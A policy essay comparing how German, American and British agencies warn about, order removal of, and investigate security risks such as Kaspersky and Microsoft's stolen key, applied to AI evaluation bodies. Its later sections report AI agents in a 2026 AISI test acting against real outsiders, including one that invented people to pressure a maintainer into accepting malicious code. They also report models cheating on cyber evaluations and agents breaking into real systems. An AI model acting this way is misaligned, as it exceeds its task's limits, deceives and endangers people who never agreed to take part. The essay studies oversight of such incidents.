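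Protect Democracy asked for the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, but the government's list contains no document described as those terms. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA among the agencies responsible for setting up the clearinghouse, so an agency that exploits flaws could learn of new ones before customers have a fix. The equities process was written for flaws that the government finds itself, and a board that meets about once a month would struggle to handle as many as AI can find. The simplest safeguard would be a published rule that the NSA may not use anything companies report to the clearinghouse.

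Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November. Conner adds that it is also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That question is the most important one for AISI, which had just gone 17 days without early access.

### A letter published in a day

The British government took a different course with the AI Security Institute's letter (2026), which Burnham's office published within a day. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These warnings were awkward for a government that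 wants AI to make Britain richer, but they would not help anyone attack a computer.

Burnham similarly said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, but he did not describe the attacks or give the numbers. The public got some idea of the trend but could not tell whether the comparison was between 12 attacks and ten or between 1,200 and 1,000.

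Burnham had a reason to publish, because the letter supports his case for an international agreement on AI, which he wants when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. His decision therefore doesn't show that Britain is open and America secretive by nature. AISI also works with Britain's security agencies (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) and presumably tells them things it does not publish. A finding that embarrasses the government, or a developer whose goodwill AISI depends on, will be a better test of its openness. Developers can keep secrets too. At the same hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

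### Why some findings should stay secret

The best argument for secrecy is that a serious test can contain dangerous information. To find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like. For this reason, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations. The NSA may also want to test models against undisclosed flaws or attack methods. Publishing these tests would give criminals the answers, and developers could train their models on the questions, which would make later scores meaningless.

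The argument is stronger for biology. Once a software company fixes a flaw, the details lose most of their value to attackers, but no one can update the human body that way. An equities process can reasonably assume that the details of a software flaw will eventually become public, but a recipe for a pathogen may have to stay secret permanently.

Secrecy can also give defenders time to prepare. If a government learns that a new model can break into power stations' computers, it makes sense to warn the operators before telling the public. And developers may show evaluators more if they know the results will not be published right away.

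These are good reasons to withhold prompts, test questions and attack programs, and sometimes to delay a report. They do not justify keeping every evaluation secret indefinitely, because buyers need to know which models have weak safeguards.

### Separating the details from the conclusion

An evaluation body could publish its conclusions and withhold only the details that would help someone cause harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already does something like this. Its public research agenda omits the details of its work on "dual-use science", meaning research that could contribute to both medicine and weapons, but it has published how models compare with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology.

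The rule works well for many findings. If a closed model can find serious flaws in industrial control software without expert help, the evaluator can say so, name the model version it tested, and state how much time it spent on the test. It can leave out the prompts and the brand of the equipment.

EternalBlue shows that the rule is incomplete. Announcing in 2012 that Windows had a serious flaw would have been harmless but useless, because only Microsoft could fix it and Microsoft needed the details. So the evaluator also has to give the full finding privately to whoever can fix the problem. For the control software, that means both the equipment makers and the AI developer.

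The rule also fails when the conclusion itself is dangerous. Someone with little training who gets instructions for a poison from a chatbot can't easily tell whether they are correct. A government that announced that a particular model's instructions were accurate would be confirming this for them. The developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards before the evaluator publishes. Since nobody can do this for an open-weight model, the evaluator may have to say only that some freely available model can give accurate instructions, without naming it.

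Cyber capabilities are different, because an attacker can easily test an open-weight model against a practice system and see whether it breaks in. A competent attacker would therefore learn little from seeing the model named, but thousands of organisations without their own testers would find out that they need to install patches faster.

| Information | Public | Private, to those who can act | Secret |
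|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model can attack industrial controls | Capability, version and length of the test | Flaws found, for the makers; full results, for the developer | Prompts and attack programs |
| Open-weight model gives accurate weapon instructions | That models of this kind have reached this level | Model's name, for health and security agencies | The instructions |
| Rules of a testing scheme | Legal basis, deadlines and how to appeal | Test results, for the developer | Test questions |
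| Choice of trusted partners | Criteria for choosing them | Names, for the developer | Names, while the model is unreleased |

Most of the American framework would become public under this rule. The government could arguably keep the names of the trusted partners secret, since a spy who wanted an unreleased model could try to steal it from the least careful of them. But it has no good reason to hide how it chooses them, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria. Whether to publish the threshold for a covered model is harder to judge, because a developer that knew the exact score might train its model to stay just below it. A general description of the abilities that count would reveal much less.

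The agency that wants to keep a secret should not decide alone which details are hazardous. The Dual_EC_DRBG standard would have passed any review in which the NSA vouched for its own elliptic-curve points. An AI evaluation body could ask an outsider with a security clearance and no role in the tests to read the full report and confirm that the public summary is fair. It could also tell Parliament or Congress each year how many reports it published, how many it withheld, and why it withheld them.

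Each secret should also have an expiry date, after which the evaluator must either publish the finding or justify a further delay. The yearly review in the American and British equities processes is too slow for AI evaluations. AISI found that open-weight models match the best closed ones at cyber tasks within four to seven months. If that holds, a warning about a closed model's abilities is most useful in the first three months.

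## From a finding to action: warnings, orders and advice

A finding that reaches the right people still changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The BSI can warn the public about a named product, CISA can give orders to other federal agencies, and the NCSC mostly gives advice, which regulators and ministers may then enforce. Germany, the United States and Britain have each had to decide what to do about Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow.

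### Germany's warning about Kaspersky

On 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BSI advised everyone in Germany to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. The BSI had never before publicly warned about a manufacturer's whole product segment, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*.

The BSI's warning, *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022), first argued that customers have to trust the manufacturer of their antivirus software. The software needs extensive rights over the computer it protects and must stay connected to the manufacturer's servers to receive updates, and customers cannot check what passes through the encrypted connection. The BSI then noted that Russia had threatened Germany, the EU and NATO. It warned that a Russian manufacturer could attack its own customers, that the state could force it to, or that somebody could misuse its software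 without the manufacturer's knowledge.

The warning mentioned no flaw specific to Kaspersky's code. The BSI told customers not to switch off their protection before they had a replacement, and advised companies to assess their own situation first. The agency thought private users were the least likely targets. Kaspersky (2022) replied the same day that the decision rested on "political grounds" and not on a technical assessment.

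Under the law at the time, the BSI could name a product and its manufacturer in a warning if the product had a security gap and there were sufficient indications that the gap endangered IT security. A security gap meant a property that outsiders could exploit to get into someone else's system or influence how it worked. The warning also had to be proportionate.

Kaspersky's German subsidiary asked the administrative court in Cologne for an emergency order against the warning. It lost on 1 April and again on appeal in Münster on 28 April. B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI* summarises the appeal ruling. The judges held that antivirus programs have a security gap because of how they work, and noted that every manufacturer had had incidents in which its software blocked computers or sent data back to the manufacturer unnoticed. By this reasoning, American and German antivirus products also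 meet the first condition, so the case depended entirely on the second. The court found enough indications of danger in Russia's conduct and threats. According to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*, it also held that the warning was not politically motivated.

Other lawyers could have reached a different conclusion. Mohr Siebeck's *Informales Verwaltungshandeln* (2026), a model answer for law students, analyzes a fictional case very similar to Kaspersky's. It treats the warning's effect on the company as equivalent to a ban, because customers can be expected to follow a federal authority's advice, but still upholds the warning. It adds that the opposite conclusion is defensible, since a company that cooperates with a state will not necessarily lose control of its software to that state.

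Both rulings came from emergency proceedings, in which judges examine a case only briefly. On 10 June the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear Kaspersky's complaint because the company had not yet gone through the main proceedings. Kaspersky has had four years to start them, but in early 2026 the Cologne court still knew of no such case, so no court has examined the evidence in full.

### What the internal documents showed

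Journalists from Bayerischer Rundfunk and Der Spiegel used Germany's freedom of information law to obtain almost 370 pages about the BSI's decision to warn against Kaspersky. BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus* describes what they found. The BSI started discussing Kaspersky barely a week after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The company then asked the agency for its backing because customers were asking whether its products were still safe. Arne Schönbohm, then the BSI's president, wrote internally that the agency should not answer. The Interior Ministry became involved and probably pushed for a warning.

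On 14 March the BSI told Kaspersky about the planned warning and gave it three hours to respond. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Research*, the email went to two shared mailboxes and Kaspersky missed the deadline. Kaspersky says it had been offering the BSI tests and audits since February, and that the BSI accepted none.

The journalists showed the documents to Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law. He concluded that the BSI had decided on the result first and then looked for reasons, although the BSI Act requires it to work from scientific and technical findings. He thought a general warning about Russian products would have been better than making an example of Kaspersky.

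The documents support his criticism of the procedure, but they are incomplete. In a letter to another applicant, the BSI (2022) said it had withheld passages about intelligence matters and the security of federal systems. Any secret evidence the BSI had against Kaspersky would be in those passages. The short deadline is harder to defend. An agency that fears sabotage has good reason to give little notice, but the BSI had already been discussing the matter for about two weeks, and one more day would have given Kaspersky a realistic chance to reply.

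The BSI has kept the warning in place ever since. A newer version of the BSI Act requires it to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. In *Kaspersky-Warnung*, a set of letters, the Kaspersky lobbyist Michels quotes from the minutes of a BSI leadership meeting on 8 December 2025. According to him, the responsible department had proposed removing the warning, but one manager objected that this would raise doubts for no reason, and the vice-president thought the grounds for it still applied. Kaspersky chose the quotations, but the BSI confirmed to heise online that it was keeping the warning and that its reasons had not changed.

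Michels argues that no incident in nearly four years has confirmed the BSI's fears. This is weak evidence against those fears, because Russia might save such an attack for an important moment. But if neither years without an incident nor outside audits count in Kaspersky's favour, it is hard to see what the company could do to get the warning lifted.

### Whether a manufacturer's country is a technical matter

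The BSI's argument against Kaspersky had a technical premise and a political one. An engineer can establish what rights an antivirus program has and whether customers can inspect its updates, but would find much the same for Kaspersky's competitors. Kaspersky differed in how likely Russia was to use this access. Estimating that likelihood requires knowledge of Russian law, the company's staff and the Russian government's intentions, which laboratory tests cannot provide.

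For the same reason, an audit would not have settled the matter. Even if auditors had found Kaspersky's code flawless, the company could have sent out a harmful update the next day. The BSI had a reasonable case for ignoring the offer of an audit, but that case relied on a judgment about Russia rather than a test of the product.

So the warning may well have been good advice, but it was not a technical finding. The BSI could have made this clearer by publishing the premise about software separately from the premise about Russia, with its engineers responsible for the first and the government or the intelligence services for the second. Readers who trusted the BSI on software but not on Russia would then have known what they were being asked to believe. The BSI could also have said more easily what would end the warning, such as a peace settlement or Kaspersky moving its update servers and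 developers out of Russia.

Kaspersky's *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposes a stricter rule that would limit warnings to flaws a patch can fix. Taken literally, this would stop the BSI from warning about the YubiKeys affected by EUCLEAK, whose owners cannot update them and arguably need a warning more than anyone.

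AI evaluation bodies face the same question when they assess foreign models. A Chinese company's chatbot resembles Kaspersky's software because users send it data and the company can change it at any time. If a German firm downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the developer has no such connection to exploit, and an evaluator would have to look for harmful behaviour trained into the model. American models carry a political risk too, because a ban like the one on Anthropic's models in June could cost European customers a service through a decision in which Europe had no say. An evaluator that warned only about Chinese models would need to explain why the American risk did not warrant a warning.

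### American orders

CISA's power to issue binding directives comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which lets the Department of Homeland Security issue compulsory instructions to protect federal systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. Military and intelligence systems are exempt. Because reasonable suspicion is enough, the department can act before anyone has proved that a product is dangerous.

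The department used this power against Kaspersky in September 2017, before CISA existed. It gave agencies 30 days to find the company's products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal, which was to start after 90 days. Much like the BSI five years later, it argued that antivirus software has deep access to computers and that Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. But Kaspersky had several weeks to respond in writing before the department made its final decision that December. Congress also banned the products from federal systems, and American courts dismissed Kaspersky's lawsuits against both measures in 2018.

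The political part of the reasoning is less of a problem in an order like this. A government choosing what to run on its own computers is a customer, and customers can refuse a supplier because they distrust its home country. In a public warning, the government tells other people what to do, and the company can lose much of its market. An outright ban goes further. The US Commerce Department imposed one on Kaspersky in 2024, and the company could make no new American sales from 20 July and had to stop sending updates at the end of September. According to heise online's *BSI*, the German agency has no legal basis for such a ban.

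Orders can also work quickly. On a Sunday night in December 2020, CISA told agencies to disconnect compromised versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, and to report back by noon the next day. For less urgent matters, a directive gives everyone the same deadline. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to adopt a strict DMARC policy against forged emails within a year, and most of the affected domains met the deadline. British ministries, which had started earlier, reached 100 per cent adoption only in 2022. The comparison is rough because the British government had also told its departments to use DMARC and the two governments counted different things.

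If a CAISI test of an AI model produced alarming results, CISA could order civilian agencies within hours to stop using the model, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else. The order's influence would depend on how much the developer valued its government contracts and whether other customers followed the government's example.

### British advice

The NCSC handled Kaspersky by issuing advice. In December 2017 its chief executive wrote to the heads of government departments, recommending that they not use Russian antivirus software on systems where Russian access would endanger national security. Two weeks after the German warning in 2022, Ian Levy of the NCSC published broader advice. He had no evidence that Russia intended to misuse commercial products against Britain, but he did not take that as proof that it wouldn't. He advised government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure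 and organisations that supported Ukraine to reconsider their use of Russian products. He thought households were very unlikely to be targets.

This advice separated the evidence from the precaution better than the German warning did. It also treated a ministry and a family differently, whereas the BSI recommended that both replace the software, even though it thought the family was at less risk. Nobody had to follow the NCSC's advice, but it was less likely to harm the company unnecessarily.

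In Britain, other bodies have to make the NCSC's advice binding. A 2021 law lets ministers restrict a supplier's equipment in telephone networks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, monitors whether operators comply. In October 2022 the government used this law to require 35 operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, more than two years after announcing the decision. The NCSC supplied the technical analysis. This division of roles lets companies talk to the NCSC without facing their regulator, but the British process is much slower than an American directive.

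| | BSI warning | CISA directive | NCSC advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Nobody | Civilian federal agencies | Nobody, unless a regulator or minister adopts it |
| What the agency needs | A security gap and sufficient indications of danger | A known or reasonably suspected threat | Its own judgment |
| Use against Kaspersky | Public told to replace the software | Agencies told to remove it | Sensitive organisations told to avoid or reconsider it |
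| Time Kaspersky had to respond | Three hours | Several weeks | No formal procedure |

### Whether an evaluator should be able to punish

Britain's separation of advice from enforcement has strong support in Germany. Bitkom wants DE-AISI to inform the government about risks without supervising companies. Euro Security's *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026) summarises Bitkom's proposal for regular situation reports, which would give early warning but leave operational responses to others. Bitkom's members would naturally prefer not to be supervised, but its argument still deserves an answer.

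Pralle and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer voluntarily tells DE-AISI about a weakness in an unreleased model, and the Federal Network Agency learns of it and asks the European Commission to use its powers against the developer. To avoid this, they suggest that DE-AISI might share only general findings with its parent agencies and keep confidential information about individual developers to itself. They also want the government to settle DE-AISI's remit soon, because a developer may hesitate to cooperate with researchers who could become regulators later.

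Wählisch is more concerned that nobody will act on what DE-AISI finds. He asks which authority could require a developer to fix a serious problem, at what point DE-AISI would have to involve the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the EU AI Office, and when it should tell the public. He would judge the institute by whether its tests led a company to change a model or an authority to prevent an incident, not by how many reports it published.

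Neither side has much direct evidence. Nobody has measured how much more developers reveal to an evaluator that cannot punish them. Huawei let inspectors read its source code even though their reports could cost it the British market, so companies may accept considerable risk to make a sale. But the inspectors could not make Huawei change how it wrote software, which supports Wählisch's argument. AISI has no legal powers, yet developers have their own interest in fixing a weakness it finds before criminals find it. An evaluator probably needs enforcement most in the few cases where a fix would be expensive or delay an important release.

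The EU AI Office combines the two roles. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary through access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Before ordering such measures, it may open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

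A developer can lawfully refuse AISI but not the AI Office, though it may cooperate less freely with the AI Office. An evaluator can learn a lot from an engineer who casually mentions that a safeguard has been behaving oddly, and engineers are less likely to mention this if their employer could be fined as a result.

### Two weeks before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a closed model in Europe on 15 June. On 1 June an evaluator finds that the model can take control of a common type of waterworks pump without expert help. The model succeeds in seven of ten attempts on a practice system.

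If the evaluator is DE-AISI in its present form, it can tell the developer, the pump's manufacturer and the German government straight away. The developer then decides whether to release the model, and has no order to appeal. The BSI could warn waterworks about the pump, but it is less clear whether it could warn the public about the model. A model that helps people break into other systems might just fit the legal definition of a security gap, if judges read the definition as broadly as they did for antivirus software, but a model that gave instructions for making a poison would not. If DE-AISI followed Pralle and colleagues' suggestion, it could tell the Federal Network Agency only that some new models can attack pumps, which is too vague to act on.

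If the AI Office makes the discovery, it can open a dialogue with the developer on the same day, and the Commission can then decide on formal measures. The developer can comment before the decision, and can later challenge a binding one in the EU's courts and ask them to suspend it. But the AI Act does not guarantee a decision within two weeks. The Commission's powers to restrict or withdraw a model are also clearest once it is on the market, and by 15 June criminals might be using it.

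Neither arrangement would reliably produce a decision in time, so both would need fixed deadlines. The timetable below would be feasible, though no current law sets these dates.

| Date | Separate evaluator and regulator | One body with both roles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Evaluator repeats the test and tells the developer and the pump's manufacturer | The same |
| 3 June | Evaluator sends the regulator a short report on this finding only | Enforcement staff receive the full results |
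| 5 June | Developer responds to the regulator and may request a second test | Developer responds to the body that ran the test |
| 9 June | Regulator allows the release, sets conditions or delays it for up to 30 days | Head of the body makes the same choice |
| 10–14 June | Developer can ask a court to suspend the decision | The same |

A single body that both evaluates and regulates saves the time needed to hand over a case, but that should be no more than a day or two. It also has to judge complaints about its own test. With separate bodies, the developer can report an evaluator's mistake to a regulator whose reputation doesn't depend on the result. The regulator needs a few technical staff of its own, or it will sign whatever the evaluator sends.

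Suppose the developer adds a filter on 6 June and the model then fails ten times in a row. This would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a model with a 25 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. After 100 failures in a row, the regulator could be fairly confident that the success rate was below 3 per cent, at least for attacks like those in the test. It could then allow the release on condition that the filter stays on and the evaluator may test new ways around it.

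It seems better for the evaluator and the regulator to be separate bodies, provided that the evaluator must report certain findings to the regulator. The law or the access agreement should list these findings in advance, for example a model's ability to disable critical infrastructure without expert help. Everything else the developer revealed would stay with the evaluator, and the regulator could not use the report to fine the developer for past mistakes. Developers would still have some reason to hide a capability on the list, but they would know what they risked by cooperating.

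The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator has not decided by 9 June. If the release went ahead automatically, the regulator would have a strong reason to hurry, but a dangerous model could reach the public because an official was ill. If the release stayed blocked, the regulator could delay any model indefinitely by doing nothing. A single automatic seven-day extension, with the regulator's reasons in writing, would limit both risks.

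## Investigating incidents, including the agency's own

Even a careful regulator will sometimes approve a product that later causes harm, and somebody then has to find out why. In aviation, this is the job of investigators who neither regulate nor punish airlines. In 2022 the United States set up a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lasted less than three years.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

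President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian spies had entered federal agencies' networks through SolarWinds Orion software. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 with 15 members from technology companies and from agencies such as the NSA, the FBI and CISA. Robert Silvers, a senior official in the department, chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. Members kept their ordinary jobs, and CISA provided the staff.

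The board interviewed people, requested documents and published reports with recommendations. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and nobody had to follow its recommendations. Its first two reports dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and with Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers.

Biden's executive order told the Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but the board never reviewed it. To do so, it would have had to ask why the NSA and CISA, which both had seats on the board, had missed the intruders for months. Officials correctly said that others had already studied the attack, but a board without government members would have found it easier to ask that question.

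### Microsoft's stolen key

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's servers issue a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of these keys, which dated from 2016, so they could make their own passes. The key was meant only for personal accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand. It stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused an outage, and did not introduce an automatic method.

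The State Department noticed the intrusion in June because its staff had written their own alert and the department paid extra for detailed logs. Customers without those logs had little chance of noticing anything.

The board concluded in its April 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It later told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it corrected its public account only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

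Without the board, Microsoft's customers might still believe the crash dump story. The board had no power to demand evidence, but Microsoft had good reason to cooperate because it sells a great deal to the federal government. A company with less federal business at stake might not have cooperated.

Microsoft had started a security programme in November 2023 and expanded it a month after the report. It tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, moved signing keys into hardware that makes them hard to copy, and automated their replacement. It had already agreed to give customers more logs at no extra charge. Most of the evidence of progress comes from Microsoft itself, and nobody outside the company has measured whether the reforms worked. In July 2025, hackers broke into many organisations through SharePoint, another Microsoft product, after the company's first fix for a flaw was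 incomplete, though this breach alone does not prove that the reforms failed.

### Conflicts of interest and the dismissals

Google competes with Microsoft for email and cloud customers, so Adkins stood aside from the Microsoft inquiry. Dmitri Alperovitch replaced her as deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but no longer worked there. Google soon used the report to promote its own office software. Critics told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that part-time members with industry jobs could not be fully independent, and that the board explained too little about who stood aside and why.

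They had a point, but people who run large cloud services know what good key management looks like. A panel of civil servants would have struggled to establish that Microsoft was behind its competitors. Still, the board could have got much of this knowledge by questioning Google's engineers as witnesses, without giving a Google executive a seat.

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had hacked American telephone companies and targeted the phones of presidential candidates. Because the order covered every committee, it is weak evidence that the administration wanted to stop this inquiry. The order still ended the inquiry, and the board never published a report on Salt Typhoon. *US Hacked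 After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026) links the dismissals to a series of attacks in November 2026. That link is unconvincing, because a board that reports months after one attack is unlikely to prevent the next.

Congress had never written the board into law, so the department could end its work with a memo. AI companies now largely control the investigation and public reporting of their own incidents, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The article describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, that would create a new board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a second proposal followed in November, with support from both parties.

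### CISA's own lapses

CISA has had security failures of its own, and the old board would have been a poor choice to investigate them because CISA supplied the board's staff. In January 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices, which give employees remote access to a network. Within days, hackers got into one of CISA's own Ivanti devices. The agency took two systems offline, including one that held information about the security of chemical plants. It found no evidence that anyone had stolen data, but it warned more than 100,000 people that their data might have been exposed. In another case, a CISA contractor left credentials in a public repository.

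These lapses show that expertise does not guarantee safety, though they do not make CISA's advice wrong, and the Ivanti flaws affected many other organisations. An agency can also lose expertise. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that around 1,000 staff have left CISA. An AI evaluation body has the further problem that its tests can harm outsiders directly, as AISI discovered in July 2026.

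### AISI's agents on the live internet

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks in which AI agents had to solve challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see what a capable attacker could achieve with the models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that the agents took against real people or organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

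In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on the vigilance of people who had never agreed to take part in a test.

AISI's security team noticed the incident on the morning of 28 July, when a test machine sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day and briefed the NCSC. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, about the incident, and the two organisations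 removed what the agent had left behind.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25–28 July | Agents act outside their task |
| 28 July | AISI's security team notices, and staff stop the runs |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its incident report |
| 1 October | AISI describes its new safeguards and says most evaluations are resuming that week |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses of the model's behaviour |

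AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. Nobody was watching the tests as they ran. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker, and conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider.

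It had recent grounds to do so. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI published a post reporting that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but in both cases the model ignores the intended limits of its task. An outside investigator would want to know who had discussed that finding with the team running the July tests, and why internet access stayed on.

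AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made with the NCSC's support before resuming the evaluations. AISI tightened control over what agents can reach on the internet, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reviewed how it designs its tests and their environments. It also built a new test based on the incident, and reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

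### Self-investigation and outside review

AISI told the public about its own incident within a week, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board took about eight months to review the Microsoft intrusion. An organisation investigating itself already knows its systems and can start immediately, which is a considerable advantage when developers replace their models several times a year.

OpenAI was slower than AISI to report an incident. In June, its agents got into a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. The company learned of this in August, but Australia's prime minister said it did not notify his government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general inbox, according to Johnson.

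Self-investigation also depends on searching the right records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test runs and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some records. Staff found them, and a fourth break-in among them, in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Preparing for an outside review had therefore improved the company's own search.

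Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude, the company's own AI, to review. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a method that catches only half of all break-ins would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and because Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. An outside reviewer could test the method better by hiding 100 invented break-ins among the records and counting how many the search finds.

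AISI and Anthropic both investigated the AISI incident, and they had different interests. AISI would look better if the model were to blame, while Anthropic would look better if the test were to blame. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs.

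AISI's researchers also tested the possible excuse that the model thought everyone it encountered was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test without real victims. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, so the problem is not unique to Anthropic.

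But AISI needs Anthropic's goodwill to get early access to its models, and both organisations benefit if the public regards the incident as closed. In August, AISI announced plans for an independent review by METR, but it had not published one on its blog by late October. METR built its testing platform on AISI's Inspect, so it is closer to AISI than an ideal reviewer would be. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar complaint from critics of Anthropic and OpenAI, who think the companies rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research.

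In that voluntary guidance, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI encouraged AI companies to work with independent auditors and to involve senior executives more in decisions to pause or restart a project. Wählisch wants firmer measures for Germany's DE-AISI, with an independent process for reviewing serious incidents and the same scrutiny of its own security that it applies to companies.

### What an AI incident board would need

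Markey's bill would correct several of the old board's weaknesses.

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order | Act of Congress |
| Evidence | Voluntary | Can subpoena witnesses |
| Members | Officials and industry experts, part-time | Five, confirmed by the Senate, at most three from one party |
| Terms | No protection in law | Five years |
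| Legal fault | Not assigned | Not assigned |

The proposed board would also study near misses, which matter because a maintainer's suspicion may be all that prevents harm. But its reviews would cover AI-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so an American equivalent of AISI's incident, in which an agent targeted an open-source project, might well fall outside its scope. A better test for review would be whether an agent acted against outsiders without permission.

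AISI's researchers had to run the model again to understand what it had done, so besides the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, a board needs the exact version of the model, the test environment and the full logs. It should be able to order a developer to preserve all three as soon as it opens an inquiry. Companies will object that this exposes valuable secrets, but the board could meet much of that objection by working on the developer's premises, as HCSEC's inspectors did when they examined Huawei's code in a secure building.

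Conflict rules will be hard to write because so many AI specialists have worked for a developer or an evaluation body. Excluding all of them would leave the board without expertise. The board could instead exclude anyone with a current job or financial interest in the field, publish members' earlier employers, and hear competitors only as witnesses. The same rules should apply to governments. Markey's board would coordinate with the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISSI, so an inquiry into CAISSI would need an exception. In Britain, a board that might have to investigate AISI should sit outside AISI's parent department.

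The board should publish its findings by fixed deadlines, perhaps a short account after 30 days and a full report after six months. It could leave out working attack methods, but neither a company nor a minister should be able to remove a passage because it is embarrassing. Whoever receives a recommendation should have to answer it publicly. American law already requires the transport secretary to respond to accident investigators' recommendations within 90 days.

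Fixed terms offer only limited protection from dismissal. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, also serve five-year terms, yet Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. A law could make such removals less useful by protecting the inquiry as well as the board's members. It could require the permanent staff of a board that lost its members to preserve the evidence, give it to a committee of Congress and publish their findings so far by a set date. Such a law would have required the Salt Typhoon investigators to publish what they knew.

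## Independence from ministers, intelligence services and budgets

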